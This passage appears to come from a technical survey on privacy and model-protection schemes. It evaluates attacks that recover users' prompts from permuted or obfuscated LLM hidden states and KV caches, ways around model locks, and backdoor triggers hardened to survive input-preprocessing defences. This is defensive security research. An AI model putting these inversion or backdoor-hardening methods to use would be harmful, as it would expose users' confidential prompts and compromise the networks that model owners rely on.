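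The two copies of $\pi$ cancel, much as the first layer of an image classifier can absorb a block shuffle. The server gets the correct result in a new secret order, and the user undoes the last shuffle. STIP comes with a proof that the final output is the same as the ordinary model's, but the proof doesn't show that the scheme keeps the data secret.

*PermLLM* (2024) and a third scheme, Centaur, use cryptography for part of the computation. They split numbers into random-looking shares held by different parties. Some steps are slow to compute on shares, so for those steps they reveal permuted values to one party, which computes on them directly.

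All three schemes rely on there being too many permutations for an attacker to try. *PermLLM* counts more than $2^{117}$ possible permutations of its attention scores, but acknowledges that the scheme has no information-theoretic proof of security. Pal, Choi and colleagues calculate in *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference* that a hidden state of 1,000 numbers has about $10^{2567}$ possible orders. As with the pixel shuffles, these counts matter only if the attacker has to guess the permutation.

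### Testing one token at a time

Suppose the provider knows the model and sees the hidden states of a 20-token prompt at some layer, without any permutation for now. The vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. In most current language models, each hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so the provider can work from left to right:

1. Run each of the 50,000 tokens through the model as a one-token prompt, and keep the one whose hidden state matches the first observed state.
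2. Fix that token, try all 50,000 as the second token, and keep the one that matches the second observed state.
3. Continue in the same way to the end of the prompt.

This takes at most $20 \times 50{,}000 = 1{,}000{,}000$ tests, because the attacker can confirm each token before moving on to the next. Testing whole prompts would take up to $50{,}000^{20}$ tests, or about $10^{94}$.

The calculation assumes that the attacker has the model's weights and sees a state for every position, and that different tokens almost never produce matching states. If two candidates matched at every step, there would be $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible prompts, and ten matches per step would make the attack hopeless. This method relies on the model's left-to-right structure, which some other attacks don't need. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025)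 reports over 90% reconstruction accuracy for two of its three attacks on models that include BERT, in which each hidden state also depends on later tokens.

Permuting the states hardly slows the attack. If the scheme shuffles the order of the tokens, the attacker compares each candidate with all the observed states, since only the first token's state can match a one-token prompt. If the scheme shuffles the numbers inside each state, the attacker sorts the numbers in the candidate's state and in the observed state before comparing them. A state of $(0.2, -0.7, 0.9, 0.4)$ might arrive as $(0.9, 0.4, -0.7, 0.2)$, but both sort to $(-0.7, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9)$. Sorting removes the effect of the shuffle, whichever of the $10^{2567}$ orders the scheme used, just as taking absolute values removed the effect of InstaHide's masks. If a scheme shuffles both ways, the attacker can combine the two methods.

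### Recovery rates in "Hidden No More"

*Hidden No More* (Thomas et al., 2025) presents both this attack and a defence. The same computation gives slightly different results on different hardware, so requiring an exact match between hidden states is too strict in practice. The attack instead adds up the differences between two states and accepts a candidate if the total is below a threshold, which Thomas and colleagues set using 50 sample prompts. A language model ranks the likely next tokens, so the attack tests about 100 candidates per token on average and recovers a 50-token prompt in about two minutes.

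They tested the attack on 1,000 passages of web text, each cut to at most 50 tokens, using hidden states from six layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They counted a prompt as recovered only if every token was right. Without shuffling, the attack recovered every prompt from Gemma and at least 99.7% from Llama. Shuffling the order of the tokens made practically no difference, and shuffling the values inside each hidden state lowered the rate slightly in later layers. When they shuffled both ways, as PermLLM does at some steps, the attack still recovered 99.0% to 99.9% of prompts from Gemma and 97.6% to 98.9% from Llama, depending on the layer.

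These rates come from two public models whose weights the attacker has. In STIP and Centaur, the server has the weights only in rearranged form and lacks the table of embeddings. Thomas and colleagues point out that many models use the same table, transposed, as their output layer, which the server has in rearranged form. If a model doesn't, the server could collect embeddings from the requests it receives. Both workarounds seem plausible, though the second requires enough traffic to cover the words in the prompt.

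*PermLLM* considers an attacker who enumerates possible inputs, but assumes that this would take exponential computing power. The matching attack shows that this assumption is wrong. However, *PermLLM* also states that the user, not the model provider, receives the permuted values. A user learns nothing by recovering their own prompt, so the attack threatens confidentiality only if another party receives those values.

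STIP and Centaur also cite a theorem about distance correlation, a measure of how strongly two sets of data depend on each other. Under this theorem, an embedding has, on average, no more distance correlation with a randomly mixed and permuted version of itself than with a single number computed from it at random. The designers concluded that a permuted state reveals less than that one number. But even one number can identify a token if each of the 50,000 candidates gives a different value. Thomas and colleagues prove that low distance correlation does not imply that data are hard to reconstruct. They also note that the theorem treats embeddings in isolation, whereas their attack exploits how each hidden state depends on the earlier tokens.

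### Adding noise or changing the key

Thomas and colleagues also tried to block their own attack by disturbing the hidden states. The table shows results for Gemma. ROUGE-L measures how much of the original word sequence appears in the attacker's reconstruction, on a scale from 0 to 1. They report the score for the layer where the attack did best.

| Change to the model or its input | Score without permutation | Score with both shuffles | Model's benchmark performance |
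|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Small noise (standard deviation 0.01) | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Larger noise (standard deviation 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| A random embedding before the prompt | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 0.89 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

Scores slightly above 100% are within the benchmark's normal variation. Neither noise nor permutation alone helps much, but small noise and permutation together stopped this attack without measurably lowering benchmark scores. This is the most encouraging result for permutation schemes, though Thomas and colleagues warn that an extension of the attack might still succeed. Their attack compares sorted lists, and noise changes the sorted order, so a method that models the noise might do much better. They also leave open whether an attacker can undo a shuffle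 that moves any number in the table of states to any position.

Another defence is to change the secret regularly. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) tests this on the key-value cache, where a language model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The attacker calibrates the attack with a probe prompt of 2,048 tokens. Across 13 model configurations and 3,000 prompts, the attack identified every token in the shuffled caches, about 117 million. When the defender replaced the secret values, recovery on a subset of 602 prompts fell to 0.4%, but recalibrating the attack brought it back to 100%. Changing the secret therefore protects only prompts for which the attacker can't recalibrate with a new probe.

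The attack recovers which tokens occur and how often, but not their order. A language model then puts them in a likely order, which restores much of the meaning. The exact wording may remain uncertain, but even an unordered list of the words in a medical question reveals a lot.

### Splitting the prompt between machines

The defence in *Hidden No More* relies on gaps. *Cascade* (2025), the preprint that describes it, divides the tokens among several machines so that none of them holds all the hidden states. If a machine sees the states for tokens 1 and 6 but nothing in between, it has to guess five tokens together before it can check them. Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so this could take

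$$256{,}000^{5} \approx 10^{27}$$

tests. Thomas and colleagues point out that at one test per nanosecond, this would take longer than the age of the universe.

That worst-case figure probably overstates the work needed to fill short gaps. The paper's own attack needed only about 100 tests per token because it used a language model to try the likely candidates first. But the recommended gaps are much longer. With groups of eight tokens spread over eight machines, each machine sees eight consecutive tokens out of every 64, and guessing the other 56 together is infeasible by either estimate.

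The attention step combines information from tokens on different machines, so additional machines receive data from two groups at once. For this step, Cascade splits the groups more finely to keep the gaps wide.

Thomas and colleagues also trained a copy of Gemma to fill in the missing text from the hidden states that one machine sees after the first layer. The reconstruction score was 0.70 when single tokens were spread over four machines, and 0.22 when groups of eight tokens were spread over eight machines. They acknowledge that Cascade has no provable security. The evidence for its protection is the amount of computation one attack would need and tests of a few other attacks.

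Cascade also gives up some confidentiality by design. At the start, each machine receives its tokens in readable form, and eight consecutive tokens can contain a name or part of an account number. An average score of 0.22 does not show whether such details leak. If the machines' owners pooled their tokens, they would have the whole prompt without any attack. The scheme therefore suits users who can split the work among companies that are unlikely to collude. In return, Cascade is much faster than Puma, a cryptographic protocol. A 128-token prompt on BERT-Large took 1.6 seconds with Cascade, 74 seconds with Puma and 0.3 seconds without protection.

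### Covariant obfuscation

A single cloud provider can run the scheme proposed by Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation*. Their system, AloePri, changes both the prompt and the model. The client starts with a model whose weights it has and does most of the work once, in advance:

1. Draw a secret permutation of the vocabulary, so that token 137, say, becomes token 40,212.
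2. Rearrange the embedding table and the output layer to match.
3. Add noise to the weights and multiply them by invertible matrices throughout the model, chosen so that their effects largely cancel.
4. Upload the altered model to the server.

To send a prompt, the client replaces each token number using the secret permutation. The server runs the altered model as usual and returns altered token numbers, which the client translates back.

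Step 3 is necessary because a permuted vocabulary alone is easy to undo. The server could recover the permutation by matching the rows of the rearranged embedding table to those of the public one. Shuffling the numbers inside each row would not prevent this, since the server could sort the numbers in each row of both tables before comparing them. Noise and general matrices change the values themselves, so neither comparison works directly.

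"Covariant" means that altering the input and running the altered model gives nearly the same result as running the original model and altering its output. Lin and colleagues write this as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[d\left(\tilde f(\phi_X(x), \phi_\Theta(\theta)),\ \phi_Y(f(x,\theta))\right)\right] \le e_C.$$

Here $f$ is the original model with weights $\theta$, and $\tilde f$ is the computation on altered data. The functions $\phi_X$, $\phi_\Theta$ and $\phi_Y$ alter the prompt, the weights and the output. The distance between two results is $d$, and $e_C$ is the permitted error. This condition keeps the answers accurate but does not limit what the server can learn.

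For secrecy, Lin and colleagues use a variant of differential privacy designed for noise in high-dimensional data. They prove upper bounds on the information that AloePri leaks, and prove that altering both the weights and the data gives a stronger guarantee than altering the data alone. However, the scheme does not have chosen-plaintext security. An attacker could submit the prompts "yes yes" and "yes no" as a pair. If each word is one token, the first prompt becomes the same number twice and the second becomes two different numbers, so the attacker can always tell which one was scrambled.

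The vocabulary permutation works like a substitution cipher on words, and it stays the same until the client uploads a newly altered model. Common tokens remain common, so the server can attack the permutation by counting how often each token appears. Lin and colleagues include this attack in their threat model, along with attempts to undo the obfuscation and attacks that train a network to reverse it. But none of these attacks uses known prompts. If a client pastes in a public document that the server can identify, the server learns the secret number of every token in that document and can read those tokens in later prompts.

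In tests on DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a model with 671 billion parameters, several attacks recovered fewer than 5% of tokens. Accuracy fell by 0% to 3.5%, and speed was about the same as without protection. Other obfuscation methods in the same comparison lost more than 30% accuracy and still let attackers recover over half of the tokens. However, the scheme's designers chose the attacks, and experience with a similar scheme shows that such figures can change quickly.

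### DeepInvert

*DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026) attacks schemes that send scrambled embeddings or hidden states. (This Huang is not the one who worked on InstaHide.) In their setting, the client runs the first few layers, scrambles the result and sends it to a server that runs the rest. The server has access to the model and the scrambling method but not the client's secrets.

Earlier attackers scrambled text of their own, using secrets they had made up, and trained a network to recover the tokens. These networks do badly when the client's secrets scramble text differently. DeepInvert also trains on the client's real scrambled data, whose tokens the attacker doesn't know. It makes two copies of each scrambled prompt, hides a few positions in one and many in the other, and trains the network to make similar predictions for both. Training alternates between the attacker's labelled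 text and the client's unlabelled data.

Huang and colleagues tested nine schemes. The table gives results for six of them on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that a model must classify as positive or negative. The last two columns give the share of tokens each attack recovered. InvBert is an earlier attack that trains only on the attacker's own text. The unprotected model, RoBERTa, was 95.4% accurate.

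| Scheme | Model's accuracy | InvBert | DeepInvert |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLMs | 94.7% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Custext ($\epsilon = 3$) | 93.0% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Datamix | 90.0% | 81.9% | 93.8% |
| TextObfuscator ($\epsilon = 3$) | 90.7% | 79.3% | 91.6% |
| Santext ($\epsilon = 3$) | 84.6% | 76.2% | 84.4% |
| ObfusLM ($\epsilon = 0.1$) | 86.4% | 26.2% | 73.5% |

ObfusLM, which applies a secret vocabulary permutation and mixes the embeddings of similar tokens, had looked fairly safe until then. The 73.5% recovery rate assumes that the attacker's unlabelled data include the prompts under attack, which is realistic for a provider that stores traffic and attacks it later. On new prompts, DeepInvert recovered 54.5% of tokens after training on 1,821 other scrambled sentences, 40.2% with 50 and 34.4% with none. Recovery fell from 73.5% to 47.1% when the attacker's own text came from Wikipedia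 instead of film reviews.

The attack also works on large models that generate text. When ObfusLM protected medical questions sent to Qwen3.5-27B, DeepInvert recovered 85.2% of all tokens and 83.9% of the sensitive ones, such as names, drugs and measurements. Some errors change the meaning. In one example, it recovered a patient's age, sex and prescription for fluoxetine, but turned "nausea" into "diarrhea" and got the temperature wrong.

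### What the privacy parameters guarantee

The parameter $\epsilon$ comes from differential privacy, which in its standard form guarantees that changing the protected input changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$. That factor is about 1.1 for $\epsilon = 0.1$, 20 for $\epsilon = 3$ and 3.3 million for $\epsilon = 15$, so a proof with $\epsilon = 15$ guarantees very little. ObfusLM uses a non-standard definition, so its $\epsilon = 0.1$ does not have the usual meaning.

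SentinelLMs and Datamix have no formal guarantee. TextObfuscator adds noise but never limits the size of the hidden states, so it has no valid guarantee either, as Huang and colleagues point out. DPNR limits each number in a hidden state separately, which is weaker than limiting the whole list of numbers. CAPE and DP-Forward limit the whole list, and they resisted DeepInvert best. At low $\epsilon$, they kept film-review classification accurate while revealing few tokens, but they were useless for finding names in text. With $\epsilon = 15$, DP-Forward held recovery of medical questions to about 8% on both large models, but the models' answers had almost nothing in common with the correct ones.

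Noise that hides individual words can preserve a review's general tone, which is all that is needed to classify it. But the noise ruins the answer to a medical question, because that depends on the exact words. Huang and colleagues found no scheme that both hid the tokens well and kept the answers useful on these harder tasks.

The DeepInvert paper did not test AloePri's covariant obfuscation, because it has no open-source implementation. Several of AloePri's designers, including its lead author, also worked on ObfusLM, and both schemes rely partly on a secret vocabulary permutation. But AloePri also transforms the weights throughout the model, and an attacker who practised on copies with made-up matrices might learn little about the client's real ones. DeepInvert's success against ObfusLM is a reason to doubt that AloePri's 5% figure will hold, but nobody has yet reported trying the attack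 on AloePri.

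## Models that work only on secretly transformed inputs

A secret transformation can also protect a network from theft, if the owner trains the network to work only on transformed inputs and gives the key only to authorised users. Researchers call this model locking. Watermarking, by contrast, hides a mark in the network so that the owner can prove ownership after a theft, but the network still works as well for the thief as for the owner.

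A thief can use any substitute key that gives correct answers on ordinary images, whereas someone who crafts adversarial examples has to fool the system under the owner's real key.

### Secret perturbations and keyed shuffles

*Protect Your Deep Neural Networks from Piracy* (Chen and Wu, 2018) describes a network trained to classify slightly altered images correctly and the originals incorrectly. An ordinary network does the reverse when it classifies a photograph correctly but misclassifies a slightly altered copy. Authorised users receive a secret module that makes the alteration. The training loss pushes the network towards the correct label on altered images and away from it on originals, and keeps the alteration small.

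The simplest module adds the same alteration to every image. The owner generates it randomly in advance, raising some pixel values by a fixed amount, lowering others and leaving the rest unchanged. A second version also uses a single alteration but optimizes it through training. A third uses a small network to produce a different alteration for each image.

Chen and Wu considered thieves who copy only the network, thieves who also guess an alteration of the right size, and thieves who obtain pairs of original and altered images and train their own module on them. These pairs are especially damaging when every image gets the same alteration, because subtracting one original from its altered copy reveals the alteration.

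AprilPyone and Kiya (2021), in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps*, rebuilt this lock for CIFAR-10. Their model was 92.89% accurate for authorised users, compared with 95.45% for an unprotected network. On unaltered images it was 14.21% accurate, where random guessing would score 10%. Kiya and colleagues object that the lock requires an extra network whose parameters the owner must keep secret.

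A keyed shuffle needs no such network. *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection* (2020) reused the block-wise pixel shuffling that AprilPyone and Kiya had designed against adversarial examples. With 4-by-4 blocks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.26% with the right key, 20.01% with a wrong key and 27.11% on plain images. Their longer study, *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (MaungMaung and Kiya, 2021), added bit flipping and FFX encryption and averaged the wrong-key results over 1,000 random keys. The table gives that study's accuracies for 4-by-4 blocks.

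| Transformation | CIFAR-10, right key | Wrong key | Plain images | ImageNet, right key | Wrong key | Plain images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffling | 92.58% | 20.23% | 27.77% | 72.41% | 13.06% | 32.98% |
| Bit flipping | 93.41% | 12.67% | 12.17% | 72.63% | 0.68% | 0.36% |
| FFX | 92.29% | 18.38% | 37.06% | 72.17% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| All three | 90.50% | 10.60% | 13.10% | 71.68% | 0.12% | 0.16% |

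Authorised users lose at most about five percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet compared with unprotected networks. The protection methods vary much more in how well they keep others out. When the secret transformation is shuffling, a thief who submits unshuffled photographs still gets the right class, out of 1,000, for a third of ImageNet images.

Larger blocks allow more keys but can make the protection useless. With 16-by-16 blocks, bit flipping has $2^{768}$ possible keys, yet the CIFAR-10 network was 88.27% accurate with a wrong key and 89.00% on plain images, compared with 92.68% with the right key.

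### Locks built like trojans

Ren, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away*, built a lock called M-LOCK using the usual method for planting a trojan. They added a small pattern of bright pixels to about half of the training images and kept the correct labels. They gave the unmarked images wrong labels. The trained network classifies well only when the secret pattern is present. A trojan's trigger has the opposite effect, causing a network that otherwise classifies well to make errors.

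Ren and colleagues put both good and bad behaviour into the same weights. They had considered a more obvious design, with a good network, a bad network and a detector that chooses between them, but a thief could keep just the good network.

The experiments compared three ways of choosing the wrong labels for images without the secret pattern. On CIFAR-10, an unprotected network reached 89.76% accuracy. With one of the patterns, the protected networks reached between 89% and 91% for all three ways of labeling. Without the pattern, accuracy was 10.20% when all unmarked images had the same label, 8.06% when the labels were random, and 1.48% when each image had the label of the class after its own in the list.

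The network with 1.48% accuracy probably has the weakest protection, even though its low accuracy makes the protection look the strongest. A network that is right far less often than chance must be recognising the images to avoid the correct answer. This one learned to name the next class, so a thief who works that out can shift every answer back by one and recover most of the accuracy. Training with random labels avoids this problem but does not always make the network unusable. On German traffic signs, a network trained this way still classified 49.36% of unmarked images correctly.

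M-LOCK's pattern is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees one marked image has the key. Seeing a digital signature, by contrast, does not let anyone produce another. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *ActiveDaemon* that M-LOCK's pattern is visible and serves only one user. Their newer lock turns a user's identity string into faint noise that differs from image to image.

*Authority Backdoor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) locks a network so that it is accurate only on images marked with a trigger, a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. The paper proposes deriving the trigger from tiny manufacturing differences that make each chip unique. Yang, Li and colleagues trained networks on images with the patch and correct labels, and on plain images with random incorrect labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard network, ResNet-18, was 94.13% accurate with the trigger and 6.02% without it. When they attacked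 their own lock, they found that a thief who has the weights does not need to see a marked image to break it.

Two standard tools for recovering trojan triggers restored only 31% and 35% accuracy. These tools look for a pattern that sends every image to one particular class, and this lock's trigger does not do that. Yang and colleagues then gave the attacker a more suitable goal, which was to find any small pattern that makes the stolen network answer correctly:

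$$\min_{m,\Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[ L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot \Delta),\, y\big) \right] + \lambda \|m\|_1.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the pattern, and the mask $m$ sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. The last term keeps the mask small. As in the bypass attack on keyed shuffling, the attacker keeps the weights of $f$ fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust only $m$ and $\Delta$.

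The attack restored the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to above 90% (the paper's text gives 91.84% and its table 94.26%). The attacker's patch worked about as well as the owner's on most of the other networks too. It did worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, restoring ResNet-18 to only 14.10% accuracy, compared with 53.03% for the owner's patch.

Yang and colleagues responded by adding heavy random noise to all training images, a method based on randomised smoothing. The table shows the results for four of the hardened networks.

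| Network and images | Unprotected network | Owner's trigger | No trigger | Attacker's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.23% | 78.48% | 14.34% | 14.18% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 99.06% | 62.75% | 14.64% | 14.24% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 56.27% | 18.52% | 12.18% | 12.86% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 85.28% | 60.88% | 31.95% | 28.10% |

The attacker's trigger no longer helps, but authorised users get a much less accurate model. The protected traffic-sign classifier is wrong on more than a third of signs, compared with 1% for an unprotected one, so few customers would buy it.

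Yang and colleagues call the hardened lock certifiable because randomised smoothing guarantees that no alteration below a certain size can change the answer. But the owner's trigger must exceed that size to change the answer from wrong to right, so the guarantee cannot rule out a thief's trigger that is just as large. They say the attack fails because the hardened network needs a noisy pattern and the search finds a clean one. An attacker could add the same noise during the search, but Yang and colleagues do not report trying this.

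### Encrypting the weights

An owner can also scramble the weights instead of the inputs. Alam, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, do this with two components of the AES cipher. The first is its key schedule, a rule that derives many keys from one master key. The second is its S-box, a fixed public table that replaces each possible byte with another. Deep-Lock writes each weight $w_i$ in binary, combines it with its own derived key $k_i$ and looks up the result:

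$$w_i' = S(w_i \oplus k_i).$$

To use the network, the software looks up each locked weight in the reverse table and combines it with $k_i$ again. With the right master key, accuracy was the same as before locking. Across 100 random wrong keys, the networks did no better on average than guessing.

Alam and colleagues then retrained the locked networks on 10% of the original training data. Accuracy stayed at the level of guessing, whereas the same attack on an earlier hardware-based lock had restored accuracy to 78.53% on CIFAR-10. This is a good result for Deep-Lock because it suggests that the locked weights are useless as a starting point. A thief would do better to train a new network on the same images.

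But this test does not include an attack on the encryption, which is much weaker than AES. The S-box is public, so anyone can reverse it and obtain $w_i \oplus k_i$. AES is stronger because it repeats the substitution over at least ten rounds, mixing the bytes and adding new key material between substitutions. Deep-Lock substitutes only once, so its security depends entirely on the derived keys.

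The AES key schedule was a poor choice for producing Deep-Lock's weight keys. For a 128-bit master key it makes only 176 bytes, and any 16 consecutive bytes are enough to calculate the rest. Deep-Lock's CIFAR-10 network has 1,250,858 weights, or about five million bytes if each is a 32-bit number, and the paper does not explain how the schedule supplies enough keys. Whether Deep-Lock repeats the schedule or extends it by the same rule, a thief who knows the original values of four neighbouring weights could probably work out all the others. A thief could easily know four if the owner started from a public network and left some of its layers unchanged.

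Standard authenticated encryption, such as AES-GCM, does not have these weaknesses. It uses the complete cipher and a new nonce for each file, so an attacker who knows some of the weights learns nothing about the others. Its integrity check would also detect a trojan edited into the stored weights. A thief who gets only the encrypted file has no usable weights to retrain, however many labelled images they have.

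AprilPyone and Kiya argue that encrypting millions of parameters with AES takes too much computation, and that a thief can steal the network once the user has decrypted it. The first objection is weak, because a modern processor encrypts more than a gigabyte per second and the weights of a ResNet-18 take up about 45 megabytes. The second is right, and *AuthNet* (2024) similarly warns that system breaches and disgruntled insiders can defeat encryption.

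Someone who controls the machine could also copy the weights of a network protected by Deep-Lock. Alam and colleagues criticise ordinary software keys for leaving an unlocked network in memory, so Deep-Lock requires the master key at every query. But the processor needs the real weights to compute the right answer, so they must exist somewhere during each query, even if only for one layer at a time. The scheme assumes that a tamper-resistant chip protects the master key, but the chip does not protect weights that the main processor has decrypted.

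*AdvParams* (2021) encrypts a trained network by changing only a small number of its weights, which lowers accuracy by up to 87.91 percentage points. The other weights remain readable, so a thief would probably have a much better starting point for retraining than with Deep-Lock.

### A key inside the network

Yan (2026), in *SpanKey*, adds the key to a network's intermediate values. The owner keeps a secret table $B$ with a few rows of numbers. For each query, the system draws random coefficients $\alpha$ and uses them to combine the rows into a key $k = \alpha^{\top}B$. In most of the experiments, it then rescales the intermediate values $h$:

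$$h' = h \odot (1 + \gamma \tanh(k)),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the effect. Every combination of the rows is a valid key, while a random list of numbers almost never is.

Training a network only with valid keys does not stop it from working with a wrong one. On CIFAR-10, such a network was 89.8% accurate with a valid key and 88.5% with a wrong one, because it had learned to ignore the key. Yan therefore added a "reject" class and trained the network to choose it whenever the key was wrong. Accuracy was then 90.3% with a valid key and 0% with a wrong one, with every rejection counted as a wrong answer. But a thief could delete the reject output and use the class with the highest remaining score, and the paper does not report how accurate that would be.

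Yan claims no cryptographic security and lists several ways around the lock, with tests on handwritten digits. A thief who learns $B$ can get 99.2% accuracy with any random combination of its rows. A thief who has only the weights gets 0.9% without a key. But if that thief replaces the final layer and retrains on 50 labelled digits, about five of each, accuracy rises to 97.9%, compared with 64.8% for a new network trained on the same digits. Retraining only the final layer worked as well as retraining everything, so the lock had left the rest of the network usable.

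### Retraining and substitute keys

Retraining also weakens the locks based on shuffling. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after a thief retrains the stolen network on a small number of labelled images. All the locks use 2-by-2 blocks. The last two shuffle feature maps (the intermediate images a network computes) instead of the input.

| What the lock shuffles | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
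|---|---|---|---|
| Input pixels (2020 test) | 18.59% | 34.44% | 46.45% |
| Input pixels (2021 test) | 33.89% | 70.69% | 78.01% |
| Feature maps in the first layer | 18.47% | 55.38% | 69.42% |
| Feature maps in the last group of layers | 87.43% | 73.28% | 94.63% |

The first two rows are for the same kind of lock. In the 2020 test, AprilPyone and Kiya had the thief shuffle the images with a made-up key, so the network had to learn a new shuffle. In the 2021 test, the thief seems to have retrained the network on ordinary images, a simpler attack that worked much better. As with LINAC, testing with made-up keys made the protection look much stronger than it was.

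With 10,000 images, a fifth of the training set, even made-up keys gave between 83% and 87% accuracy for locks with 4-by-4 blocks. MaungMaung and Kiya count this as resistance because it is six or seven points below the accuracy with the real key. Chen and Wu similarly argue that a small loss matters, because a one-point gain in a leading network can count as a breakthrough. But neither test shows how much an attacker gains by stealing the network, which requires a comparison with a new network trained on the same images. Yan provides this comparison, but the shuffling papers do not.

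A thief can also search for a substitute key without changing the weights. MaungMaung and Kiya tried the kind of guided search that had broken bit flipping as a defence against adversarial examples. With 4-by-4 blocks on CIFAR-10, the keys it found gave 80.97% accuracy against FFX, 37.44% against bit flipping, 25.66% against shuffling and 11.00% against all three combined. FFX had withstood the search when used as a defence against adversarial examples. They explain that the network gets almost no information from the encrypted values, so a thief only has to find the positions that FFX leaves unencrypted.

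The number of keys is again a poor guide to security. The lock on the last group of layers has $2048!$ possible keys, about $10^{5894}$, but the search found a substitute that gave 89.30% accuracy, compared with 95.21% for the real key. A nearly correct key also works almost as well as the real one. Swapping two entries of the correct 4-by-4 shuffling key lowers accuracy by only 1.79 points on average.

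The guided search is also a weak way to look for a substitute key. The layer that Rusu and colleagues trained to bypass LINAC gave higher accuracy on ordinary images than the real key did, so a thief could use it as a full substitute. But the attack used the full training set, and a thief who had that could also train a new network from scratch. A bypass for a 4-by-4 shuffle is so small that far fewer images might be enough to train it, but the papers on these locks do not test this. *Turn Passive to Active* (Xue, Zhang et al., 2023), a survey of such locks, found almost no research on ways to bypass them.

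A secret input transformation can still stop a thief who has no labelled images and doesn't know how the transformation works. A thief with a few hundred labelled images can often recover much of the accuracy by retraining the network, at least on small images in ten classes. None of these studies retrained a protected ImageNet network, which might require many more images. The owner also has to store the key wherever the network runs, so someone who breaks into that machine to copy the weights may well find the key too.

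## Input preprocessing against trojan triggers

M-LOCK and Authority Backdoor use a trigger to protect a network from thieves, but an ordinary trojan works against the network's owner. The owner may have downloaded the network, or trained it on images from strangers, and does not know what the trigger looks like. The owner can try to defend against the trojan by changing every input before it reaches the network. A trojaned network has learned to react to one pattern, such as a small square in a corner, so a change that damages the pattern may stop the trojan even if the owner does not know what the pattern is. It is difficult to damage the pattern while keeping photographs recognisable.

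### Autoencoders, flips and shrinking

Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) made an early attempt in *Neural Trojans*. They trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, but also to give an answer chosen by the attacker, different for each network, when shown a 4 printed in a computer font. The trojans worked on 99.2% of printed 4s. Their defence was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. They trained it only on handwritten digits, so it rebuilt handwriting well and printed digits badly. With the autoencoder in front of each network, 9.8% of printed 4s still produced the attacker's answer, and accuracy on handwriting fell from 97.77% to 95.41%.

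The defence was stronger than the figure of 9.8% suggests. The ten secret answers were the ten digits, and any network has to assign each image one of them, so a network without a trojan would match the attacker's answer 10% of the time on average. Liu and colleagues also found that the trojaned networks behind the autoencoder agreed with a trojan-free one on 96.8% of printed 4s. But the test was easy, because the trigger filled the whole image and the attacker did not try to get past the autoencoder.

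A trigger can become much less effective when its position or brightness differs from that in the training images. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, tested this on CIFAR-10 networks that reacted to a 3-by-3-pixel square in one corner. Moving the square by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also weakened it sharply, but brightening them made no difference.

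This suggested two defences that need very little computation. One flips every image left to right. The other shrinks it by four pixels and places it at a random position on a black background. On a ResNet-34 network, flipping reduced accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point and shrinking by about three, compared with five to seven for an autoencoder. The table shows attack success rates for three kinds of trigger. To counter these defences, the attacker creates "hardened" triggers by randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned images during training, so that the network learns the trigger in many positions and sizes.

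| Trigger | No defence | Flipping | Shrinking | Hardened, flipping | Hardened, shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid patch | 100% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Faint patch | 100% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Symmetrical pattern | 98.7% | 98.8% | 4.8% | 97.3% | 98.7% |

Flipping never worked against the symmetrical pattern, which looks the same in a mirror. Once the attacker had hardened the triggers, neither defence worked against any of them. Hardening also helps the attacker when images with the trigger are printed and then photographed from different distances. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, found that the ordinary trojan failed on such photographs and the hardened one succeeded.

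Attackers then used the defence's own transformations as triggers. In *BATT*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) poisoned 5% of the training images by rotating them 16 degrees and giving them the target label. They rotated the other images by random angles of up to 10 degrees and kept their correct labels, so the network learned to react only to larger rotations close to 16 degrees. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.70%, and 99.66% for a version that shifts images six pixels to the right. These triggers have no patch to damage, and a rotated image stays rotated after shrinking. In the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn that triggers built to survive transformations, or tailored to each image, can get around defences that act on the input.

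### The trade-off between removing triggers and keeping accuracy

A defender could respond by changing images more drastically. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *REFINE*, tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with a patch trojan by gradually strengthening two defences. They widened the border in the shrinking defence, and they also strengthened BDMAE, which hides parts of the image and has a generative network fill them in. Stronger settings lowered both the attack success rate and clean accuracy. The network's internal features for clean images also moved further from their original values.

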